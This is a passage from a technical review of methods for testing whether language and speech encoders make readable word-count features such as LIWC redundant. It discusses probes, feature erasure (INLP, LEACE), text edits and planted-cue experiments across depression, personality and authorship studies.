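Adding LIWC hardly changed the results, and none of the eight differences survived the correction for multiple tests. With the text and speech vectors, shuffled LIWC did about 0.006 worse than no LIWC at all (0.002 − 0.008). The extra columns therefore made prediction slightly worse, and the information in the real profiles roughly offset that loss. With WhiSPA, people's own profiles were no more useful than other people's.

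The largest difference, 0.024 for rotated LIWC, comes mostly from DAIC-WOZ, where it was 0.084. Yeh and colleagues warn against taking it as evidence that named categories help the classifier. Logistic regression with the usual squared penalty on its weights gives the same predictions after a pure rotation, so details such as scaling are a likelier cause.

### A test that could not succeed

The lack of significant results is little evidence that LIWC makes no difference, because the test could not have produced a significant result. Yeh and colleagues treated each collection as one observation and used a sign-flip test. If LIWC makes no difference, each of the five differences is as likely to be positive as negative, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. In the most extreme result, all five differences have the same sign, which happens in two of the 32 patterns. The smallest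 possible p-value is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

With the text and speech vectors, intact LIWC features predicted better than shuffled ones in all five collections, by 0.003 to 0.013. Five out of five is the strongest result the test allows, but its p-value was 0.25 after correction for eight comparisons. For a single comparison to reach significance, the researchers would have needed at least nine collections, all with the difference in the same direction. They acknowledge this limitation and present the test as a check on whether the direction is consistent.

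The sizes of the differences are more useful. The 95% interval for the gain from adding LIWC features ran from −0.004 to 0.008 with the text and speech vectors, and from −0.021 to 0.010 with WhiSPA. These intervals are rough because they come from only five collections, but a large average gain looks unlikely for these classifiers.

To check that the procedure could detect anything, Yeh and colleagues applied it to Sentence-BERT embeddings, which they added to XLSR-53 speech vectors. Intact embeddings beat shuffled ones by 0.082, about ten times the largest corresponding difference for LIWC, although this difference was not significant after correction either, for the same reason. So the method can produce larger differences when features carry more information about the person.

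The comparison isn't quite fair to LIWC, though. Adding intact Sentence-BERT to the speech vectors raised the score by only 0.046, so adding the shuffled embeddings, with their 768 useless columns, had lowered it by about 0.037. Shuffled LIWC has far fewer columns and lowers the score less. Sentence-BERT was also the first source of text information in its test, whereas LIWC was added to vectors that already included Sentence-BERT or had training related to meaning. Adding LIWC to XLSR-53 alone would be a good test of redundancy. If LIWC helped there but stopped helping once Sentence-BERT was present, the two probably overlap.

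### A probe that failed

If the vectors already contained the LIWC categories, a decoding probe should be able to recover them. Yeh and colleagues tested this with a ridge regression for each category. Averaged over the categories, R² ranged from −0.16 to −2.14 across all collections and sets of vectors, which means that on average the probes did worse than guessing each category's mean. This study therefore does not support the claim that the encoders had already learned LIWC.

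A poor probe result is also weak evidence that the encoder has not learned the features. The Sentence-BERT and XLSR-53 vectors together have 1,792 columns, and the probe was trained on about 150 people in DAIC-WOZ and about 40 in MODMA. Yeh and colleagues fixed the ridge penalty α at 1, which is almost no penalty with so many standardised columns. Such a regression can fit the training data nearly perfectly and still predict poorly for new people, even when the vectors contain the information.

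The probe seems unstable. With WhiSPA vectors, a third of the categories had an R² above 0.10 in DAIC-WOZ, but none did in E-DAIC, although both collections contain the same type of English interview. Tikhomirova and Wulff used about 10,000 words for their probes. A fair test of LIWC would need many more transcripts and a penalty chosen on separate data.

### Did LIWC carry any signal?

LIWC features can't improve a classifier if they are unrelated to depression. Yeh and colleagues measured the relation with Cohen's d, the difference in means between the depressed group and the other group, in standard deviations. Their self-focus measure averages the d values for first-person singular and first-person plural pronouns. The table shows it next to the result for singular pronouns alone, with 95% intervals in brackets.

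| Collection | Self-focus | First-person singular |
|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.10 (−0.11 to 0.31) | 0.36 (0.04 to 0.68) |
| E-DAIC | 0.15 (−0.05 to 0.35) | 0.32 (0.05 to 0.59) |
| EATD | −0.09 (−0.38 to 0.23) | −0.06 (−0.49 to 0.37) |
| MODMA | −0.36 (−0.81 to 0.05) | −0.18 (−0.82 to 0.36) |
| PDCH | −0.29 (−0.77 to 0.14) | 0.02 (−0.35 to 0.40) |

Every interval for self-focus includes zero, and the sign differs between the English and Chinese collections. But in both English collections, depressed people said "I" more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, consistent with earlier research. The self-focus score hid this difference because it averages "I" with "we", which depressed people used slightly less in DAIC-WOZ and about as often as other participants in E-DAIC. The low self-focus scores in MODMA and PDCH also come mostly from "we".

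The three Chinese collections showed no sign that depressed people used "I" more. Speakers of Chinese often leave pronouns out, and the Chinese dictionary recognised a smaller share of the words. The samples are also small. PDCH includes only 14 people without depression, and half of the people in EATD produced 68 tokens or fewer. The lack of a pronoun signal is enough to explain why adding pronoun features did not improve prediction in these collections.

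It doesn't explain the English results. Besides "I", depressed people used more words about anxiety (d = 0.64 in DAIC-WOZ and 0.60 in E-DAIC) and health (0.49 and 0.54). A d of 0.6 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66 for a single category. These are among the largest of about 30 values for each collection, so chance has probably inflated them somewhat, but the same categories stand out in both collections. LIWC therefore carried some signal, yet adding it to the text and speech vectors raised macro-F1 by only 0.012 and 0.006. The LIWC features could be redundant, or there could be too few people to estimate weights for over 100 extra columns well.

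### Life stories and five traits

Arumugam, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *FACET*, found gains for some personality traits. They used interviews in which 1,332 people aged 55 to 64 from the St. Louis area told their life stories, averaging about 2,500 words. The participants had also completed a long personality questionnaire that divides each Big Five trait into six narrower facets.

The embeddings were mean-pooled vectors of 4,096 numbers from Mistral, an open language model that received no further training. Of the 75 readable features, 65 came from LIWC and 10 from a list of emotion words. A network learned a separate representation for each facet and combined the six to predict the trait score. The table shows R² on 266 people held out of training.

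| Trait | Features only | Embedding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.129 | 0.319 | 0.328 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.048 | 0.109 | 0.180 |
| Extraversion | 0.101 | 0.178 | 0.154 |
| Agreeableness | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| Neuroticism | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Arumugam and colleagues report that the features lowered the mean squared error by 8% for conscientiousness and 6% for agreeableness. The error also fell by 1% for openness, which they don't count as a benefit, and rose by 3% for extraversion.

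For openness, the features alone explained 0.129 of the variance but added only 0.009 to what the embedding explained, as we would expect if the embedding already contained most of their predictive information. The change for neuroticism was equally small, but because neither the features nor the embedding predicted it at all. Looking only at the gains would not distinguish these two cases.

For conscientiousness and agreeableness, the two sources together explained more than the sum of what each explained alone. That is possible, but it can also be a sign of noise. All the results come from one data split and one training run, with no confidence intervals, and the paper advises treating differences of a few hundredths in R² only as indicative.

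Other results in the paper suggest that the gains depend on the network. When Arumugam and colleagues combined the embedding and the features with learned weights instead of placing them end to end, the improvement for conscientiousness shrank from 8% to about 1%. For extraversion, the features now helped slightly, and for openness they raised the error by 12%.

They also trained plain networks on the raw inputs. The network with both inputs had a lower error than the one with only the Mistral embedding for every trait except conscientiousness. The two networks may have differed in other ways. But if the list of traits that benefit changes with the network's design, it can't be a reliable guide to what Mistral has learned.

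A dependable gain would not prove that the embedding lacks the features either. With data from about 1,000 people, a network may not learn to extract pronoun rate from the embedding's 4,096 numbers even if they encode it, so supplying the rate directly could still improve prediction. The gain might also come from length rather than the psychological categories, because one of the 65 LIWC columns is word count.

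The study also found lower AUCs than the Reddit results, despite using much longer texts. With life stories of about 2,500 words and the data split by person, the average AUC for telling high from low facet scores was between 0.61 and 0.69, depending on the trait. Facets are narrower than traits and may be harder to predict, but it would still be surprising if a model could predict personality from 90-word Reddit posts with an AUC of 0.82 without any help from recognising the author.

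### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different combination of results.

| Explanation | Features alone | Features added to the embedding | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The embedding contains the features | Predict the label | No gain, narrow interval | A well-tuned probe recovers the features |
| The embedding has other evidence that does the same job | Predict the label | No gain, narrow interval | A well-tuned probe fails |
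| The features carry no signal | No better than chance, narrow interval | No gain | None needed |
| The study is too small | Wide interval | Wide interval | An artificial feature of known strength also goes undetected |
| The classifier can't use the features | Predict the label | No gain, or a loss | Another way of combining them produces a gain |

All of these tests need texts by new people, not just new texts by the same people. The results for features alone are the easiest to get and should come first, because if a feature never predicted the label, there is little point in asking whether the encoder has made it redundant.

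Even when a probe succeeds, the classifier may be using other information in the embedding. A stricter test uses residualisation to remove everything in the embedding that the features can predict. If the classifier was using that information, its performance should drop, and adding the features back should recover most of the loss. The test requires many more people than features, because otherwise the regression will remove much of the embedding by chance.

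A researcher can check whether a study is large enough by adding a column of random numbers to the embedding. The column is generated so that its average differs between the two groups by, say, 0.3 standard deviations, about the difference for "I" in the English interviews. Repeating this many times with new random numbers shows how often the procedure would detect a feature of that strength. If it rarely does, finding no gain from the real pronoun rate is very weak evidence that the encoder has already learned it.

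If a classifier handles the combined input poorly, the researcher can train one model on the embedding and another on the features, then combine their two scores in a regression fitted on people whom neither model has seen. The regression has only two weights to estimate, and neither the scale of the embedding nor the number of LIWC categories can interfere with it. If this improves prediction where concatenating the embedding and the features did not, the features added predictive value that the first classifier missed.

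## Does a match with a feature show that the model relies on it?

A match with a feature does not show that the model relies on it. An embedding can record a feature that the classifier does not use, and the classifier's score can correlate with the feature because both correlate with something else. To test reliance, researchers have to intervene. They can edit the text, erase the feature from the embedding, or train a model on data with a planted cue. Interventions can also mislead, and erasure in particular can make it seem that the classifier used a feature when it did not.

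### A classifier that ignores pronouns

Suppose an encoder's embeddings consist of two numbers. The first is 1 if a text is about health and 0 if it is about work. The second is the percentage of words that are "I", "me" or "my". A depression classifier uses the first number as its score and ignores the second.

| Speaker | Topic | Classifier's score | Pronoun rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | Health | 1 | 9% |
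| Depressed | Health | 1 | 8% |
| Depressed | Health | 1 | 7% |
| Depressed | Work | 0 | 4% |
| Other | Health | 1 | 8% |
| Other | Work | 0 | 5% |
| Other | Work | 0 | 4% |
| Other | Work | 0 | 3% |

Replacing every "I" with "she" would not change any of the classifier's scores, even though the usual comparisons all suggest that it relies on pronouns. A probe recovers the pronoun rate perfectly, and the rate correlates with the classifier's score at 0.94 overall and 0.93 within each group. Ranking the speakers by pronoun rate gives an AUC of 0.75, the same as the classifier's.

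A regression on both topic and pronoun rate would reveal the mistake, because topic explains the scores completely. But a researcher would run that regression only if they had thought of topic.

### Encoders keep what their task never needed

Real encoders also hold information that is useless for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, they used only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense. The probe was 82.8% accurate on an LSTM that averages over words, and 82.9% accurate on the same network trained on equally many pairs of mixed tenses.

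Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still almost the same whether or not the training pairs varied in tense.

Their method of sorting sentences by tense agreed with the probe's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got into the training data. To avoid this problem, the researchers used an artificial task in which the encoder had to judge whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it from the embedding well above chance. Larger networks retained more of this irrelevant information than smaller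 ones.

### Editing the text

The most direct test of reliance is to edit each text, run the encoder and classifier again, and average the change in score:

effect = score(edited text) − score(original text)

Changing a feature on its own is easy if the feature is a column in a table. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) notes that removing a concept directly can work for such data, but is harder when no change to the words would change only that concept. Length and pronoun rate, though easy to count, are hard to change without changing anything else.

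Cutting a text makes it shorter but also removes content. A researcher can separate the two effects by scoring three versions of a 200-word answer: the full text, the first 100 words, and the first 100 words twice. The last two have the same content, so a difference between their scores comes from length or from the oddness of the repetition. The full text and the repeated one are equally long, so a difference between their scores comes mostly from what the speaker said in the second half.

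Padding has similar problems. A neutral sentence such as "The interview took place on a Tuesday" adds a new subject, and meaningless filler is unlike anything in the training data. The position of the padding also matters because encoders give more weight to the start of a text. If repetition, neutral sentences and filler all move the score by a similar amount, length is the most likely cause, because the three kinds of padding have little else in common.

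Replacing "I" with "she" turns "I couldn't sleep" into "She couldn't sleep", which is about someone else's insomnia. A good classifier should probably lower its score because the meaning has changed, even if it doesn't count pronouns. Mechanical replacement can also produce ungrammatical sentences such as "she am tired", and the score may change only because of the bad grammar.

Some edits lower the pronoun count without changing who the text is about. "I got up and I made tea" can become "I got up and made tea", and "I think it will rain" can become "It will probably rain". If these edits don't change the score but the switch to "she" lowers it, the classifier is responding to whose experience the text describes, not to the pronoun rate. The researcher should also change a similar number of unrelated words to see how much the score moves after any edit.

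### Erasing a feature from the embedding

Rewriting thousands of texts is laborious, so many researchers change the embedding instead. Iterative null-space projection, or INLP, comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It starts by training a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property. The classifier's weights w, rescaled to length 1, give a direction, and the method removes the part of each embedding that lies along it:

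x′ = x − (w · x) w

It then trains a new classifier on the result and removes that direction too. It repeats this until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to the vectors of words associated with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still identify gender 85.0% of the time. A neural network that takes the embedding as input may therefore still use a feature that INLP has supposedly erased.

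*LEACE* needs only one step. Its guarantee rests on a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every category has the same average embedding. For a numerical feature such as length, the condition is instead that every embedding dimension has zero covariance with the feature, and the guarantee covers only linear regression with squared error.

For a single numerical feature, the formula simplifies to a close relative of residualisation:

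x′ = x − (ẑ − mean of ẑ) × cov(x, ẑ) / var(ẑ)

The main difference is that ẑ, the length that a linear regression predicts from the embedding, takes the place of the text's real length.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test whether a model relies on a property. They erased a grammatical property from BERT's last layer with INLP and measured how well BERT could still identify the words of a sentence. The words were in BERT's input, so its accuracy before the erasure was 94%. Almost any damage to the vectors could lower accuracy, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had removed.

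| Property | Probe's accuracy | Most common class | Word accuracy, random erasure | Word accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe could find where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's accuracy, so BERT evidently did not need it in linear form at that stage. BERT may have used the information earlier. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, erasing phrase boundaries from some middle layers did lower accuracy.

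They also erased the distinction between pronouns and all other words, which lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words from 57.0% to 55.0%. Random erasure lowered it by 0.5 to 0.9 points, so the effect specific to pronouns was between 1 and 1.5 points. This effect is small, and it concerns whether a missing word is a pronoun, so it is not evidence about how a classifier uses the pronoun rate of a whole text.

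INLP often removes so many directions that the results are hard to interpret. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the experiment with two methods that remove less, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which runs from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. The table shows BERT's word accuracy, which was again 94% before erasure.

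| What they removed | Grammatical role | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, with INLP | 9% | 15% | 73% |
| As many random directions | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Property, with mean projection | 79% | 65% | 87% |
| As many random directions | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Property, with LEACE | 87% | 71% | 90% |
| As many random directions | 94% | 94% | 94% |

For two of the three properties, random erasure did more damage than INLP. That comparison was hardly fair, because INLP had used 779 directions for grammatical role and 765 for detailed part of speech, and BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions. Removing that many random directions leaves little or nothing of the vectors.

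The gentler methods confirm that BERT relies on part of speech, but less than INLP suggested. Erasing the broad categories lowered performance by 21 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE, although all three reduced a probe's accuracy to about chance. The layer with the largest effect can also depend on the method. In another rerun, *LEACE* found that erasing part of speech had the largest effect in layer 11, whereas with INLP the effect was largest in layer 6.

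### When erasure blames the wrong cue

Even an erasure method that changes little can give the wrong answer when two cues are correlated. Suppose we use LEACE to erase pronoun rate in the eight invented texts. Topic correlates with pronoun rate, so LEACE also has to subtract part of the topic number, and the classifier's AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.56. INLP would lower it further, to 0.5. Its first round would delete the pronoun number, but topic would still predict pronoun rate, so the second round would delete topic too. Either result would look like strong evidence that the classifier relies on pronouns, even though it never used them.

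To control for correlated properties, Elazar and colleagues give the model the true value of the erased property and retrain its last stage. If performance recovers, they conclude that losing the property is enough to explain the damage. This control would not catch the mistake in our example, because a retrained classifier that is given the pronoun rates could add back exactly what LEACE subtracted from topic and return to 0.75. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recover in this way even when the erasure has removed other properties. Editing the pronouns in the text would give the right answer, because the topic would stay the same.

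The directions erased to remove a concept can easily include correlated cues. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* set up the most favourable conditions possible for a probe to learn only the concept, and the probe still gave some weight to other features.

The feature can also overlap with the label itself. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that erasing such a feature across a whole collection must either destroy the linear evidence for the label or leave the feature readable among texts with the same label.

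To see why, suppose that 75% of the speakers who often say "I" are depressed, compared with 25% of those who rarely do. Suppose also that depressed speakers score 1 point higher than other speakers who say "I" equally often. That alone would make frequent users of "I" score 0.5 points higher on average than rare users. Erasure has to make these two averages equal, so frequent users must now score 0.5 points lower than rare users, both among depressed speakers and among the others. Anyone who knows who is depressed can then use this difference to infer who often says "I".

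He and colleagues found such traces after LEACE in all four image encoders they tested on photographs of faces. An experiment in *LEACE* suggests that the same happens with text. The researchers erased gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies and measured the gap in how well a classifier recognised men's and women's professions. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings. Gender differences that remained within each profession would explain the rise.

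He et al. propose a version of LEACE that erases the feature separately within each label's examples. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE. It would not help with the eight-text example, because topic and pronoun rate are also correlated within each group of speakers.

### Planting a cue and looking for it

Another approach is to train a model that must rely on a known cue, then check whether an explanation finds it. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this with film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They added invented tokens to copies of some texts, and those tokens alone determined the copies' labels. In the simplest version, one token meant a positive label and another a negative one. In harder versions, the label depended on a token appearing with a second one, or on which of two tokens came first.

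Two checks confirmed that the models used the cue. Models trained on the mixed data correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts that had the cue, while models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts.

Bastings and colleagues then tested salience methods, which score each word by its importance to a prediction. Several use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the word's vector moved slightly. For BERT, ranking words by the size of this gradient put 87 to 100% of the planted tokens at the top. Multiplying the gradient by the word's own vector, a popular alternative, found only 29 to 59%. For an LSTM, multiplying often worked better. It found every cue that consisted of one token, whereas gradient size found only 37% of these in the Wikipedia comments. Each figure comes from one training run, but the gaps are large enough to show that a method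 that works on one model may fail on another.

The experiments also show that a word's apparent importance depends partly on what replaces it. One of the methods, LIME, repeatedly hides random words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. With BERT, it usually found the cues more reliably when it replaced hidden words with the token for unknown words than with BERT's mask token. This may be because the mask token did not occur in the classifier's training. Deleting words worked worse on average than using either token.

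Salience methods highlight individual words, so they can't easily reveal that a model relies on the length of a whole text. Comparison with readable features can. Researchers could test this by making all texts with one label longer, training a classifier, and checking whether word count comes out as the main explanation.

### Teaching a model to use length

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, carried out the first half of such a test. They used language models of up to 8 billion parameters as classifiers. For each task, they took one label's training examples from its shortest texts and the other label's from its longest. They sorted the test texts into six bands by length. After training on 200 such examples, the models did better on texts whose length matched the examples for their label.

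Sixteen examples in the prompt, with no further training, had a similar effect. The bias generally appeared with about eight or more examples. On one dataset, an average length difference of about three tokens between examples with different labels was enough to produce it. Among models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, larger ones were not consistently more or less susceptible.

When Schoch and Ji gave the further-trained models 16 randomly chosen examples in the prompt, the length bias largely disappeared. Examples with the opposite length pattern gave the models the opposite bias.

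They also swapped which label got the long examples, so differences between the labels themselves can't easily explain the results. But something that varies with length, such as sentence structure, still could, because they selected naturally long and short texts instead of editing them. Cutting or padding the test texts would show whether length itself is responsible.

### Where an encoder recognises an author

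Kulumba and colleagues could not use probes to explain why their late-interaction encoder recognised authors so much better than the one with mean pooling. They used a method called patching to find out where the two encoders processed the evidence of authorship.

The researchers took 148 sets of three passages, each about 130 tokens long: an anchor, another passage by the same authors, and one by different authors. While an encoder processed the passage by different authors, they replaced its vectors at one layer with those from the passage by the anchor's authors. If the final ranking was then correct, they concluded that the layer carried the information needed to recognise the authors. Recovery first exceeded 75% at layer 10 with mean pooling and at layer 16 with late interaction.

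Kulumba and colleagues propose that the cause lies in training. Mean pooling gives every token an equal share of each correction, so the encoder has to spread the evidence of authorship across the whole passage before averaging. Late interaction corrects only the best-matching tokens, so the encoder can keep refining individual tokens in its upper layers. Some information about word order survives averaging, because each token's vector in this kind of encoder already reflects its position and neighbours. Kulumba and colleagues' claim that averaging discards word order is true of fixed word vectors, but not fully true here.

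The patching results are puzzling, however, because the curves start near or below chance. If the researchers replaced every vector at a layer, all later layers would receive exactly what they would get from the matching passage, and recovery should be complete at any layer. The replacement may have been partial, which makes the exact layer numbers uncertain. Because patching moves all the information in a layer at once, it can help locate the evidence of authorship, but it can't show whether that evidence is word length, the use of "we" or something nobody has listed.

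### Why correlations are still worth computing

Intervention takes much more work than correlation. Once a researcher has encoded 1,000 texts, correlating the classifier's scores with 100 LIWC categories takes seconds. Testing every category with one edit per text would require 100,000 edited texts, and someone would have to write and check each one before encoding it.

Researchers can also compute correlations without access to the model's weights. Companies such as OpenAI offer encoders that customers can use only through an interface, so customers can't erase a feature from the middle layers. Sometimes even the original data are unavailable. He and colleagues describe hospitals that share embeddings in place of medical images, and a hospital could do the same with interviews. Researchers who receive only embeddings and a table of word counts can still compare the two, but they can't edit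 the original sentences.

For some purposes, it is enough to know that an embedding contains certain information. If an embedding reveals a patient's gender or past treatment, sharing it is a privacy risk even when the hospital's classifier doesn't use that information. Ravichander and colleagues also defend probes as a way to learn what information later users could get from an embedding, since they may train new classifiers that use it.

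They add that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If suppressing a property leaves performance unchanged, the model can do the task as well without that property. A probe that fails despite plenty of data and sensible settings is also a good reason to test other features first.

Even a misleading correlation can be a useful start. A researcher who found the 0.94 correlation in the eight texts would first edit the pronouns and see no change in the scores. They would then look for something else that varies with pronoun use, and topic would be an obvious candidate.

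## What do word counts miss, and can richer readable features supply it?

Word counts miss how a word is used, and a list of features can't explain anything that depends on features it leaves out. Encoders and language models can now score texts on broader features, such as how angry a passage is or whether its writer sounds polite. These scores usually predict better than counts, but they make mistakes that a count can't make, and some no longer measure what their names suggest.

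### Words without their context

Each of these invented sentences would mislead a simple count of emotion words.

| Sentence | What a count finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not happy with any of it" | A positive word ("happy") | Negation |
| "I slept pretty badly" | A positive word ("pretty") | Word sense |
| "Great, another night without sleep" | A positive word ("great") | Irony |
| "My sister cries every day" | A sad word ("cries") | The sadness is the sister's |

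LIWC has a separate category for negations such as "not", but it doesn't connect them to the words they negate. This could matter for depression, because in two of the Chinese collections that Yeh and colleagues analysed, depressed people used more negations than others, by 0.63 and 0.98 standard deviations. If some of those negations came before positive words, the counts made these speakers look more cheerful than they were. In a third collection, depressed patients used more positive-emotion words than people without depression (d = 0.49). Negation may partly explain this, but the counts can't confirm it, and the collection includes very few people without depression.

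Misreadings mostly add noise when they are equally common in every group, but do more damage when one group uses the misread word more than another. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared dictionaries with data-driven methods for estimating the well-being of US counties. The dictionaries gave inconsistent estimates because language use varies with region and social circumstances.

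A single common word can reverse a correlation. If a dictionary counts "lol" as positive and people in less happy counties write it more often, those counties can get higher positivity scores.

| County | Well-being in a survey | Other positive words | "lol" | Total positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | 3.0% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| B | 7.0 | 2.8% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| C | 6.5 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 3.6% |

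Including "lol" among the positive words changes their correlation with well-being from 1 to −1. The total doesn't show this problem, so a researcher has to check which words contribute most to a category and read some of the texts that contain them.

### Unrecognised words and empty categories

Word counts also leave out words that aren't in the dictionary. Yeh and colleagues measured coverage, the share of a transcript's words that were in the LIWC dictionary, and counted how many categories had no matching words.

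| Collection | Language | Median tokens | Coverage | Empty categories per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | English | 1,293 | 95.6% | 12% |
| E-DAIC | English | 849 | 95.6% | 24% |
| EATD | Chinese | 68 | 82.4% | 43% |
| MODMA | Chinese | 641 | 72.3% | 12% |
| PDCH | Chinese | 1,855 | 82.8% | 13% |

LIWC can misinterpret a phrase even when its dictionary covers every word. In "not happy", for example, it still counts "happy" as a positive word. Low coverage can also lower scores, because LIWC divides by all the words in a text, including those it doesn't recognise. If it misses a quarter of the words at random, a category that should score 4% will score 3%. In practice, the missing words are unlikely to be random and probably include slang, names and unusual terms, which some speakers use more than others. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the software has to split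 the text into words before looking them up.

Short texts have more empty categories because of the same chance variation that makes their pronoun rates unreliable. A category with a true rate of 0.1% will be empty in 93% of 68-word texts but only 27% of 1,293-word texts. So two groups with identical habits will have different numbers of empty categories if one group talks for longer, and a classifier could use the zeros as a clue to length.

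A category that almost nobody uses can also show a moderate effect size. In EATD, only one of the 30 depressed people and none of the 132 others used any word about death, yet the difference between the groups had a d of 0.43.

### What is not on the list

Word counts would miss some information even if the dictionary categorized every word correctly. In the earlier example, length and pronoun rate explained half of the variance in a classifier's scores. We can't tell from the R² whether the other half comes from meaning (such as what the speakers said about their lives), from noise, or from a cue that nobody listed, such as the interviewer's habit of asking some people more personal questions.

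Researchers can check how much of what the readable features leave unexplained is noise. They can split each interview in two, score both halves with the encoder and subtract the scores that the readable features predict. If the remainders are unrelated across the two halves, they are mostly noise. If people with a high remainder in one half also have a high one in the other, the encoder is picking up something stable, and researchers can look for it by reading the interviews with the largest remainders.

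Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025), in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, built a system that keeps the listed and unlisted parts separate. It decides whether two texts have the same author. Gram2Vec, the program that counts grammatical features, describes each text with more than 600 numbers, and the cosine between the two descriptions gives a similarity s. A neural model then predicts how far s is from the right answer, which is 1 for the same author and −1 for different authors. The final score is

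score = s + r

where r is the predicted correction. If the score is above a threshold, the system decides that the texts have the same author. The table shows AUCs with LUAR, an encoder trained to recognise authors, as the neural model.

| Texts | Gram2Vec alone | LUAR alone | Gram2Vec plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
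| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Russian forum comments | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The combined system is nearly as accurate as LUAR, and the size of r shows how much the neural model had to change. Zeng and colleagues turn this into a number they call interpretability confidence. When the system decides that two texts have the same author, it is

(1 + s) / (1 + s + |r|)

For a decision of different authors, 1 − s replaces 1 + s. On Reddit the average was 0.65.

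In one example, two passages of fan fiction had a Gram2Vec similarity of 0.20, below the threshold of 0.5. Adding the correction of 0.82 raised the score to 1.02, so the system correctly decided that the same author wrote both. The interpretability confidence was 1.20/2.02, or 0.59.

That seems to give the features far too much credit, since they alone would have given the wrong answer. The formula measures s from −1, so even a similarity of zero adds to the confidence. With s = 0 and r = 0.54, the system would predict the same author and report a confidence of 0.65, exactly the Reddit average, although the features showed no similarity. The 0.65 therefore doesn't mean that readable features account for two thirds of a typical decision. The share of decisions that the correction reverses would be easier to interpret.

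Zeng and colleagues explain the match by features that the two passages share, such as passive sentences and a lack of commas. But both passages have characters from the video game series *Kingdom Hearts* and involve something in a mirror or behind glass. They may well come from the same story. The correction of 0.82 could reflect this shared content, which Gram2Vec's features don't cover.

Adding more features did little to close the gap. Zeng and colleagues tried a second set that covered emotion, readability, vocabulary richness and other properties. Without the neural correction, this set raised the AUC by 0.03 on Amazon reviews, 0.01 on fan fiction and not at all on Reddit. Some of the gap probably comes from how the system uses the features. A cosine gives every standardised feature the same weight, whereas a classifier could learn that commas are more informative than numerals. The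 neural correction therefore makes up for both cues missing from the list and listed cues that the cosine weighted badly.

### Scoring categories with an encoder

*SENTECON* (Lin and Morency, 2023) makes LIWC sensitive to context by keeping its categories but replacing word counts with embeddings. It averages the embeddings of all the words in a category, then scores a new text by the cosine between the text's embedding and that average. A text can therefore score high for anger without containing any word from the anger list. A second version, SenteCon+, instead averages the embeddings of whole sentences that contain a word from the category, taken from the same kind of text as the one under study.

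Lin and Morency tested both versions with the encoder MPNet. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions from a simple linear classifier.

| Input | Emotion in lines from *Friends* | Sentiment of film-review sentences | Sentiment of full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common class | 48.1 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| LIWC counts | 46.5 | 67.8 | 76.7 |
| SenteCon | 47.7 | 86.5 | 84.2 |
| SenteCon+ | 54.6 | 88.0 | 86.3 |
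| MPNet embedding | 58.9 | 89.5 | 89.2 |

Six people also rated how strongly each of 100 lines from *Friends* expressed each category. SenteCon's scores agreed with these ratings significantly better than LIWC's counts did. But after Lin and Morency trained MPNet further on the *Friends* data, SenteCon's scores agreed with the ratings less well than the counts did, even though such training improved prediction. On film-review sentences, SenteCon built on an encoder trained for that task scored 93.4%, the same as the encoder itself.

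The category scores can predict very well even when they no longer match what their names mean. All 52 are computed from the same embedding, so a linear classifier can combine them to recover much of the information it needs, whatever they are called. A good control would be to build 52 central vectors from random groups of words. If those predicted equally well, the category names would explain nothing about the prediction.

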